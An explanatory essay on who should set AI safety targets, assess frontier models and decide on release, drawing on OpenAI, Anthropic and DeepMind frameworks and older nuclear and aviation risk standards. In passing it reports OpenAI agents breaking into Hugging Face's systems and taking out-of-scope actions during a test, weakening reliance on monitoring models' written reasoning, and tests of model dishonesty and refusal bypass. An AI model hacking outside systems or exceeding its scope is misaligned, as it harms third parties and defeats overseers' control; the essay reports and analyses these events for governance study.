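# Should AI safety researchers set safety targets or advise on release and governance?

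## The tasks safety researchers perform and who decides on release today

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how developers can prevent it. They work at the companies that build these systems, universities, nonprofit organisations and government institutes. Besides technical findings, companies and governments now ask them what would count as safe, whether a given model meets that standard, whether its developer should release it, and what the law should require. People in the field disagree about which of these questions researchers should answer and which they should leave to company leaders, governments or the public.

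Most of the disagreement concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing one, its developer runs evaluations, structured tests of what the model can do and how it tends to behave. An evaluation for biological risk might test whether the model can help someone fix a failing laboratory procedure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's testers estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model by testing a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests and giving it the best software tools available. They treat the result as a lower bound because someone may later find a better way to draw out the same ability.

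Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, and restricting who gets access. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. When a developer launches a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety test results.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised stronger protections) to the safeguards each one requires. It also sets out who decides on release. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the features that recur across companies include conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and some form of internal and external oversight. OpenAI's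 framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. At High, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

### Five tasks

Suppose a company has trained a model called Heron, which is unusually good at biology.

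Someone first has to state what "acceptably safe" means for Heron. The company might promise not to release any model that adds more than one in a million (an invented figure) to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. That is a safety target, a stated standard that a system or developer must meet. A microbiologist can help word it precisely, but deciding how small a chance is small enough, given what Heron could do for medical research, is outside microbiology.

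The second task is assessment. Researchers test Heron, hire people to attack its safeguards, and estimate the residual risk. They might conclude that Heron probably meets the target, but that their uncertainty range includes risk levels above it.

The researchers then advise the company to release Heron to the public with its biology functions switched off, and to open those functions to vetted laboratories a month later. To give this advice, they have to consider things the target leaves out, such as the benefits of release and what rival companies already offer.

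Heron's chief executive then decides whether to follow the advice, release the model in full, or withhold it. Whoever makes this decision accepts the residual risk on behalf of the company and, in effect, everyone else exposed to it.

Some months later, one of the researchers testifies before a legislature in favour of a bill that would bind every developer to Heron's target. This is campaigning for public policy, which addresses lawmakers and the public rather than an employer and concerns the whole industry rather than one model. Companies campaign too, and OpenAI has promised to advocate for international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

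One researcher could do the first three tasks in a week and report them all in one memo, and readers might not notice where it shifts from measurement to recommendation.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI has published its procedure in unusual detail. The central body is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders from several departments. Under the framework of April 2025, a model passes through these steps:

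1. OpenAI's staff write a threat model for each area of dangerous capability, describing how severe harm could come about, and set thresholds to match. The areas are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models.
2. Staff check whether the framework covers the new model. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally counts, as do agents for internal use that substantially advance the frontier. In unclear cases the group decides.
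3. Staff run automated evaluations and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", which can include laboratory studies and tests by outside assessors.
4. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk.
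5. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend release, request more testing, or recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release.
6. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
7. The Safety and Security Committee of the board can review the decision and demand reports. The board may reverse it.

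OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the document, has the same order: the group gives guidance and leadership decides.

The group has less influence than the list suggests in some ways and more in others. Leadership appoints its members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". But the group does more than assess risks. "Sufficiently" has no numerical definition, so when members find that safeguards sufficiently minimize a risk, they are judging how much risk is tolerable as well as measuring it. They also approve the threat models and review proposed changes to the framework before leadership decides on them. In the terms used for Heron, the group helps set the target, carries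 out the final stage of the assessment and gives the advice.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. Section 6 of the new document assigns duties to legal entities rather than to kinds of expert. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for it in the EU, where its board oversees systemic risk. The section refers readers to the procedure above for details of who approves a deployment.

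Under the Preparedness Framework, a harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer governance framework sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident, following California's statutory definition of catastrophic risk. Lawmakers have therefore settled part of the question of which harms OpenAI must assess. OpenAI still decides how much residual risk is acceptable, and it commits to writing down a justification each time, informed by the Safety Advisory Group and, where available, outside experts. The group may propose changes to this framework too, as may the general counsel, the security chief and other executives, in a process run by the legal department.

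Both documents deal mainly with release, while OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, covers the whole path from training onward. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages: research, when the model stays inside isolated systems; internal deployment, when OpenAI's own staff use it for real work; and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. Internal deployment is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), adds that OpenAI wants safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, throughout training, and accepts that they will slow its releases.

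There are now several decisions rather than one. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions at each stage but is not required to, and the board committee oversees them. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and if colleagues disagree about publishing it, the group decides. This is the one matter on which it has the final say.

These procedures may change soon. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) set out tighter controls after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026),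 but it does not appear to have published it by 1 December 2026. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework and linked to its April 2025 announcement. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was "working on a framework" to codify its training practices. This may or may not be the new Preparedness Framework.

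In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. But Astra, a model with advanced hacking ability, reached the threshold first, and OpenAI had written its latest public rules before it had such a model.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the government institutes

At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together judged whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate, under the October 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. If they decided to deploy a model, they first had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body. The board approved changes to the policy. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, so a scientist shared in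 the decision, whereas sitting on OpenAI's advisory group does not in itself give anyone a share.

At Google DeepMind, committees had the final say. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, staff prepared a safety case for any model that had reached one of the company's thresholds, and the model could not be generally released until an internal governance body judged the case adequate. Anthropic and Google DeepMind revise these rules often, so details may have changed since. At all three companies, a person or committee inside the company made the release decision.

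Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both examine frontier models, sometimes before release. They can test only as far as developers give them access, and they can report their findings to the developer, to their own governments and often to the public. Neither government gave its institute the power to approve or forbid a release. The British government set up its institute as a research body, explicitly not as a regulator, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but does not enforce them. Of the five tasks, the institutes perform assessment and some advising.

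On 18 November 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts, none of which is law yet. The panel proposed that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. Independent, state-licensed auditors would test models against those standards. State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). If legislators adopted all of this, the state would set the targets and the auditors would do much of the assessment. Companies would still make ordinary release decisions, subject to the standards and the emergency power.

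Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to create a body to set safety standards without government oversight, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reported that OpenAI has given four outside assessors access to its internal models and systems. The assessors evaluate and publish their findings but do not decide on release.

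OpenAI's leaders think society should have a say in some decisions about AI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they think society should decide how far, but that they left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. OpenAI has also written that whether to proceed with AI that improves itself without human direction must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026). It is hard to tell from either statement how a public choice would reach the person who approves a release.

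### Four positions on the researchers' role

A person could hold any of these views about what safety researchers should do:

- **Targets only.** Researchers state what a system must achieve to count as acceptably safe. Others check whether it does, and others again decide what to do about it.
- **Assessment only.** Governments, company leaders or the public set the target. Researchers estimate whether a model meets it and how sure they are.
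- **Targets, assessment and advice.** Researchers set the standard, measure the model against it and recommend for or against release. Somebody else decides.
- **All of that, and campaigning.** Researchers also argue in public for particular laws and policies.

None of the four gives researchers the release decision. OpenAI's arrangement is closest to the third, but its Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, who need not be researchers, and the group sets targets jointly with the executives it advises.

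The first position would keep researchers out of release decisions and politics, but it would still let them judge how much risk other people should bear and for what benefit, because setting a safety target requires that judgement. It also takes measurement away from them, although that is the work their training most obviously fits them for. This reverses the usual model of scientific advice, in which scientists estimate how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and people who answer to the public decide how much of it to accept.

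## What a safety target is and how one is set

How much of a safety target scientists can supply depends on the kind of target. Developers and regulators use four kinds.

### Four kinds of target

A tolerable-risk level is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026).

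A capability threshold triggers stronger protections when a model reaches it. OpenAI has one for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it delivers a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) singled out this threshold in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* because most companies' thresholds contain no numbers.

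A pass mark for safeguards is the score a model's protections must reach in a test. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty "restricted" queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons.

A specification of behaviour describes how the system should act. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, ranks OpenAI's own rules above those of a business that builds a product on the model, and the business's rules above the wishes of the person using it. Testers can check whether a model complies in the situations they think of, but it may act differently in others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, they kept to one limit, not manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit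 of what OpenAI had taught them.

Of these four, only the tolerable-risk level specifies a probability of harm. A company that adopts any of the others still accepts some probability of disaster, even if no one has calculated it.

### How older fields chose their numbers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, adopted its safety goals in August 1986. Its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of engineers and scientists, had called for numerical goals in 1979, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island, and published a trial version the following year. The commissioners invited public comment on a draft and tried the goals out for two years before adopting them.

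The commissioners first said that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals, and should be no more dangerous to society than other practical ways of generating electricity. They then put numbers to these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Americans at the time had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit on prompt death worked out at about 1 in 2 million a year.

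The 1 in 2,000 figure is a statistic, but the commissioners chose 0.1% based on their view of what counts as insignificant. There is no reason in reactor physics to choose 0.1% over 1% or 0.01%.

In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, the lawyer who ran the public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. He thought that evaluations of risk should be based on public opinion, and that the public had too little information to form an opinion. In response, HSE published figures for comment in 1988. It revised the document in 1992 and extended the approach to other industries in 2001.

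HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for a worker, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for a member of the public. It treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit, a rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). HSE based the workers' limit on death rates in the most dangerous established occupations. It made the public's limit ten times stricter because other people impose the risk on them. HSE also proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year.

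Aviation's one-in-a-billion target comes from a calculation. British airworthiness officials developed the approach in the 1960s to decide whether automatic landing systems were safe enough, and later applied it to Concorde. The US Federal Aviation Administration put the figure into its guidance in the 1980s. The aim was for new aircraft to be no worse than the ones people were already flying in, so the calculation starts from the accident record of the time, about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Officials then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible system failures that could destroy it, and divided by a hundred to get one per billion hours for each. The European guidance calls this assumption arbitrary.

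In all three fields, technical staff helped draft the numbers and a public authority adopted them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The numbers also rest on comparisons with risks people already faced, which officials could look up. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes to start from.

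### From a tolerable risk to a pass mark

Before testers can use a tolerable-risk level, someone has to translate it into a test result. The table shows this translation for Heron, the invented biology model, using invented figures. The harm is a biological attack that kills thousands.

| Step | Figure | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Highest tolerable yearly chance of an attack that would not happen without AI, for all models together | 1 in 100,000 | Value judgement |
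| 2. Number of models with Heron's abilities | 10 | Measurement |
| 3. Heron's share of the total | One tenth, or 1 in 1 million | Value judgement |
| 4. Heron's users | 100 million | Measurement |
| 5. Users who seriously attempt an attack in a year | 1 in 50 million, or 2 people | Measurement, on thin evidence |
| 6. Extra chance that an attempt succeeds if Heron helps fully | 1 in 1,000 | Measurement, on thin evidence |
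| 7. Highest tolerable share of attempts in which every safeguard fails | 1 in 2,000 | Arithmetic |
| 8. Share of attackers whom account monitoring misses | 1 in 20 | Measurement |
| 9. Pass mark: highest tolerable share of attackers who get past Heron's refusals | 1 in 100 | Arithmetic |
| 10. Confidence required that Heron meets the pass mark | 95% | Value judgement |

Without safeguards, two attempts a year, each with an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of success, would add about 1 in 500 to the yearly chance of an attack. To reduce that to one in a million, the safeguards can fail in at most one attempt in 2,000. Monitoring misses one attacker in 20, so the refusals can let through at most one in 100. To show with 95% confidence that the refusals meet this limit, testers would have to stage about 300 attacks, each a sustained effort by a skilled person, and have none succeed.

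Three of the ten steps are value judgements, which are easy to miss once the calculation has produced a number. Step 3 divides the risk equally among ten models. The company could argue for a larger share because Heron has more users, and a regulator could give a newcomer nothing because the existing models had used up the total. Step 10 is a value judgement as well as a statistical one, because the right level of confidence depends on how bad it would be to pass an unsafe model. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

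The measurements also have weaknesses. If 20 people a year attempted an attack instead of two, the pass mark would tighten to 1 in 1,000, and testers would need about 3,000 staged attacks. Nobody knows the true number of attempts to within a factor of ten. Step 9 also assumes that refusals and monitoring fail independently, but somebody clever enough to get past Heron's refusals is probably good at avoiding detection too. The European Union's code of practice requires a safety margin to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, later improvements to the model, and people who get round the safeguards. Setting its size is partly a judgement about how cautious to be.

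Researchers have started to build such calculations for real risks. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into steps, estimates how often each step would succeed without AI, and uses test scores to estimate how much AI changes those rates. Its developers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, which offer many more past cases to learn from than biological terrorism does.

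### What AI developers have adopted

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety frameworks of twelve leading AI developers and found that none had worked down from a tolerable level of risk in this way. The reviewers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, and they scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. No company paired the severity of a harm with a maximum probability. None documented how it had decided what risk to tolerate, and almost none mentioned seeking outside guidance. Eight scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds because they used undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set any criterion of acceptable risk for its misalignment thresholds, which concern models that pursue aims their developers did not intend.

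Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores depend heavily on SaferAI's idea of a good framework, which the reviewers call aspirational, and on their judgement of how fully a passage meets each criterion. The reviewers also assessed companies' documents rather than their actions. Anyone can check that the probabilities are missing by reading the documents, without relying on the scores.

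OpenAI has defined how severe a harm must be to count, most recently as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but not what probability of that harm is acceptable. xAI has used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. California's statute, from which OpenAI took its figures, covers risks that are "foreseeable and material", so a developer still has to decide what probability is material. HSE also defined a large accident as 50 deaths, but it specified a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year, so an engineer can compare a plant's risk with that figure.

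xAI came closest to a numerical pass mark. Besides its limit of one in twenty restricted queries, it required a "dishonesty rate" below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Stelling and colleagues wrote that no company had specified a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, which seems too strong, since one in twenty is measurable. What xAI's figures lack is a link to harm. If each attempt at a forbidden question had an independent one in twenty chance of getting an answer, a person who rephrased it fourteen times would probably succeed. And it is hard to see what tolerable-risk level would lead to a model that may be dishonest in almost half of its test answers.

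A company that sets its own target can also drop it. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. In August, xAI removed the thresholds from the final version of the framework.

Some companies have tied their targets to what their competitors do. Under the version of its policy that the reviewers examined, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released equally dangerous abilities without those safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI has a similar clause. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. This approach counts only marginal risk, which is the increase over some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers choose different baselines, including human performance, an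 earlier state of the world, their own last model and their rivals' models. They warn that the total risk can then rise gradually while every company reports a small increase. In the Heron calculation, this would mean skipping step 1 and letting each developer claim its own one in a million.

Ziosi and colleagues also explain why capability thresholds are a poor substitute for risk levels. A threshold describes what a model can do, but the danger also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well defended their targets are. A company that ignores these factors has trouble explaining why a given ability calls for its chosen safeguards rather than weaker or stronger ones. Developers also have not worked out how to add up separate risks, so a model could pass in every category, including biology and cybersecurity, without anyone asking whether the total risk is acceptable. The two reviews are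 not fully independent, since Henry Papadatos of SaferAI is an author of both.

### Two proposals for common targets

In a September 2026 essay, Pachocki proposed that companies' voluntary commitments become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until such shared limits exist, because he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the essay as a call for mandatory safety rules from inside a company that was using AI to speed up its own research.

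Pachocki's limits would apply to development, so a company could fail to meet them before it had anything to release. He gives no numbers and does not say who would choose them. OpenAI's main method for checking how its models' training carries over to new situations is to read the reasoning they write out before they answer, and he reports that the company is becoming less able to rely on this. He also thinks it is becoming harder to tell how capable the models are. The limits would therefore come into force just as researchers were losing some of their ways to test whether a model met them. A regulator could stop any developer that cannot show that it meets the limit, but then gaps in the science could be enough to halt development, and Pachocki does not say whether he wants that.

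TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* raised the political difficulty of getting governments and competing companies to agree on limits before commercial and national-security pressure makes slowing down too hard.

The other proposal is the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning. Common standards would remove the temptation to copy the least careful rival, and researchers at these companies know the most about which tests work. But without government oversight, the companies that profit from a release would also decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

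American nuclear utilities set up something similar in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations writes standards and inspects its members' plants, often going beyond what the law requires. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has its own safety goals and can shut a plant down. The AI companies' body would have no such regulator above it unless legislators created one, as California's expert panel has recommended for that state.

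### Should researchers set the target?

The main argument for having researchers set safety targets is that other people write targets nobody can test. Two honest assessors could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it poses "material" risk or provides "meaningful uplift". A legislator who tried to be more exact might choose something measurable but irrelevant, such as the share of dangerous questions a model refuses on the first attempt. Setting a useful target requires knowing that attackers rephrase their questions, that test scores depend on the tools the tester gives the model, and that 300 staged attacks are feasible when 3,000 may not be. In the nuclear case, the advisory committee's engineers called for numerical targets before the commissioners had any.

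But researchers can know how to measure a risk without knowing how much of it other people should accept. In Heron's case, the people who might die in an attack and those who might benefit from faster vaccine research have a claim to be heard on that. Researchers also differ from the public in ways that could affect their choice. Many work for the companies whose models they judge, and many entered the field because they were unusually worried about AI, so they might accept too much risk or too little. OpenAI appears to accept that the public has some claim here. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on the same day as Pachocki's essay, says that artificial general intelligence "must be democratically governed" through informed public debate.

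The two arguments are compatible if setting a target consists of two jobs. Researchers could design the scale and explain what each point on it would mean in deaths, delays and lost benefits, and a public authority could choose the point. Ziosi and colleagues divide the work in roughly this way when they list who should solve each open problem. They name developers, safety researchers and experts in fields such as biosecurity for modelling risks. For the criteria of acceptable risk, they add standards bodies, specialists in ethics and risk governance, and affected members of the public.

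This division is imperfect because the choice of scale can settle part of the question. Aviation's limit is a rate per flight-hour, so the number of crashes it permits rises with traffic. A limit per AI model would permit more total risk each time a company released another model, whereas a limit for the whole industry would force companies to compete for shares of it. The American nuclear goals protect the average person near a plant but, unlike HSE's 50-death criterion, give no special weight to an accident that kills many people at once. Engineers can call all of these technical definitions, and a minister who receives only one may not notice that it already includes a choice about fairness. For the division to work, researchers would have to offer several scales and explain whom each favours.

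Another solution is for elected politicians to give experts the authority to decide. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a hypothetical government-run AI programme. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or forbid major steps, and the project would define risk thresholds beyond which development must stop. The board's members would then act for the public, but they would still need some basis other than their expertise for choosing the number. Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are in a similar position. They often have technical backgrounds, but they hold office because the president appointed them and the Senate confirmed them.

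There is therefore little case for having researchers set the target alone, and even less for leaving them out. Developers' frameworks currently have the faults of both arrangements, because company staff decide how much risk is tolerable without asking the public and mostly fail to state it in measurable terms.

### Problems that a target leaves out

A measurable target may have another drawback, even if the right people set it. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai argues that solving some safety problems can make the world less safe. Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has written about AI risk for many years. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or commonly overlooked.

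Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release a system while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but may well release it despite an unsolved problem they do not understand. When researchers solve a legible problem, they remove a reason to wait. Very powerful AI is then released sooner, which leaves less time to solve the illegible problems. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has little or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. The most useful thing a researcher can do, in his view, is make illegible problems legible, which he thinks is almost as good as solving them.

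A chatbot's willingness to help with biological weapons is a legible problem. Dai left illegible examples out of the original post because he thought most readers wouldn't recognise them as real problems. His later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research.

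The argument applies especially to safety targets, although Dai does not discuss them. A target makes solving a legible problem a condition of release. Heron's makers promise to withhold it until fewer than one in 100 attackers can get past its refusals. Once researchers achieve this, the company can publicly justify releasing it. If Heron also gives governments subtly bad advice, a problem no test covers, the target won't stop the release and may speed it up.

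Several readers replied that leaders do not wait for such problems to be solved. One pointed out that in 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to drive companies to release a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. If so, solving a visible problem does not bring a release forward, because the problem was not delaying it. Dai conceded that his argument then covers only the problems that are likely to delay a release, which are far fewer. But Pachocki has since given a reason to think that some exist. He expects AI progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", and if he is right, better monitoring would let OpenAI go faster.

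A commenter gave a more detailed reply about the case that had prompted Dai's post, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic. The commenter argued that if Carlsmith did not work on the specification of how Claude should behave, the specification would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The commenter also thought that problems are easiest to solve once they are legible, because researchers can then run experiments on them. Dai had left tractability out of his comparison, but this reply suggests that it should be included.

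Dai raised an objection that he attributes to Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback. The objection is that some obscure problems can't be solved until more visible ones are. For example, people may have to learn to align present models before they can align much stronger ones. Dai responded by asking whether some less visible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on. Another commenter criticized training on human feedback more harshly than Dai did, and considered it an example of visible progress that makes the obscure problems worse.

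No one in the exchange offered a measured case in which solving a safety problem brought a release forward, so the size of the effect is unknown. It is probably small for the many problems that companies would not have waited to solve, and larger for those that a target makes conditions of release. It would be better to keep targets, since a company without one can release whenever it likes, and to require developers to search for dangers that their targets do not cover. In the SaferAI review, all twelve companies scored 10% or less on this, and Stelling and colleagues found no framework with a process for identifying new kinds of risk.

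## What a release decision involves beyond the target

A company whose model meets the safety target still has to decide whether to release it, and to whom. It can publish the model for anyone to download, sell access to it, give access only to a few vetted customers, delay the release, or keep the model for its own staff. Several of these options may meet the same target, so the company has to choose between them on other grounds.

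### What the company has to weigh

The benefits of a release depend on who gets access, and tests for dangerous abilities don't measure those benefits. Most of Heron's benefit to vaccine research would come through a few hundred laboratories, so its makers could secure it without opening the biology functions to the public. A model that finds flaws in software would need to be available much more widely, because almost every organisation has software to repair.

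Some releases are easier to undo than others. If a model runs on the company's own servers, staff can add a safeguard overnight or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them, and the company cannot recall the copies. Somatirtha reports in *OpenAI Pulls Brakes on Open-Weight AI Model* that Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model in July 2025 so that staff could run more safety tests before taking a step they could not reverse.

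Companies also learn from use, because millions of users find faults that a few dozen testers miss. OpenAI promises in its framework to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. The chance to learn from users is a good reason to release early when failures are small and easy to see, but a poor one when the risk involves biological weapons, since the first evidence of failure might be an outbreak.

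Delaying a release reduces the company's sales, and patients may wait longer for a drug that the model would have helped to find. Precautions can also be expensive. OpenAI wrote that raising the security of its research environments had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

A company that withholds a model may still use it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, data generation and work by AI agents, and that it had no plans to release the model (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. An unreleased model can do harm from inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI test, so withholding them from the public would not have prevented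 the attack.

### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI tried a compromise in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, by releasing it in stages. It warned that people could use the model to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text. It released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after reporting that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

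While OpenAI held back the full model, other people could build it themselves. An undergraduate announced that he had reproduced it, and two master's students published their own version in August. Shevlane's thesis *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on interviews with 42 members of the AI research community, found that staged release depends on coordination. It also describes OpenAI's caution as a departure from the customs of the profession. AI scientists routinely uploaded their models so that colleagues could check and extend the work, and the field judged those models as science rather than as potentially hazardous machines. No regulator had asked OpenAI's researchers to act differently.

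Later restrictions have mostly limited who may use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The company hoped to eventually allow general use of similar models, after trying out new safeguards on its less powerful Opus models. In June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the Trump administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

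### When a rival may fill the gap

Rivals' actions can reverse the advice on whether to release a model. In an example with invented numbers, two advisers agree that a model would cause 0.5 serious incidents per 1,000 years if their company released it. The target allows 1, so the model passes. They also agree that a rival sells a model that would cause 2 per 1,000 years with the same users. If the company withholds its model, those users will move to the rival's with probability q and otherwise go without.

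Withholding the model therefore carries an expected risk of 2q. Releasing it carries a risk of 0.5, so release changes the risk by 0.5 − 2q.

| Probability that users move to the rival (q) | Risk if the company withholds | Risk if it releases | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −1.1 |

An adviser who puts q at 0.1 thinks release makes people less safe, while a colleague who puts it at 0.8 thinks release makes them safer. They accept the same target and test results, and further tests of the model would not settle their disagreement, because it is about customers. The company's sales staff probably know more about customers than either of them.

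The formula treats all users alike, which may be reasonable for accidents, since they can happen to anybody. But a person planning a cyberattack would look for the model with the weakest safeguards, even if a safer one was on sale. Releasing the safer model would draw careful customers away from the rival but not the attacker, so for deliberate misuse the benefit of release is probably smaller than the table indicates.

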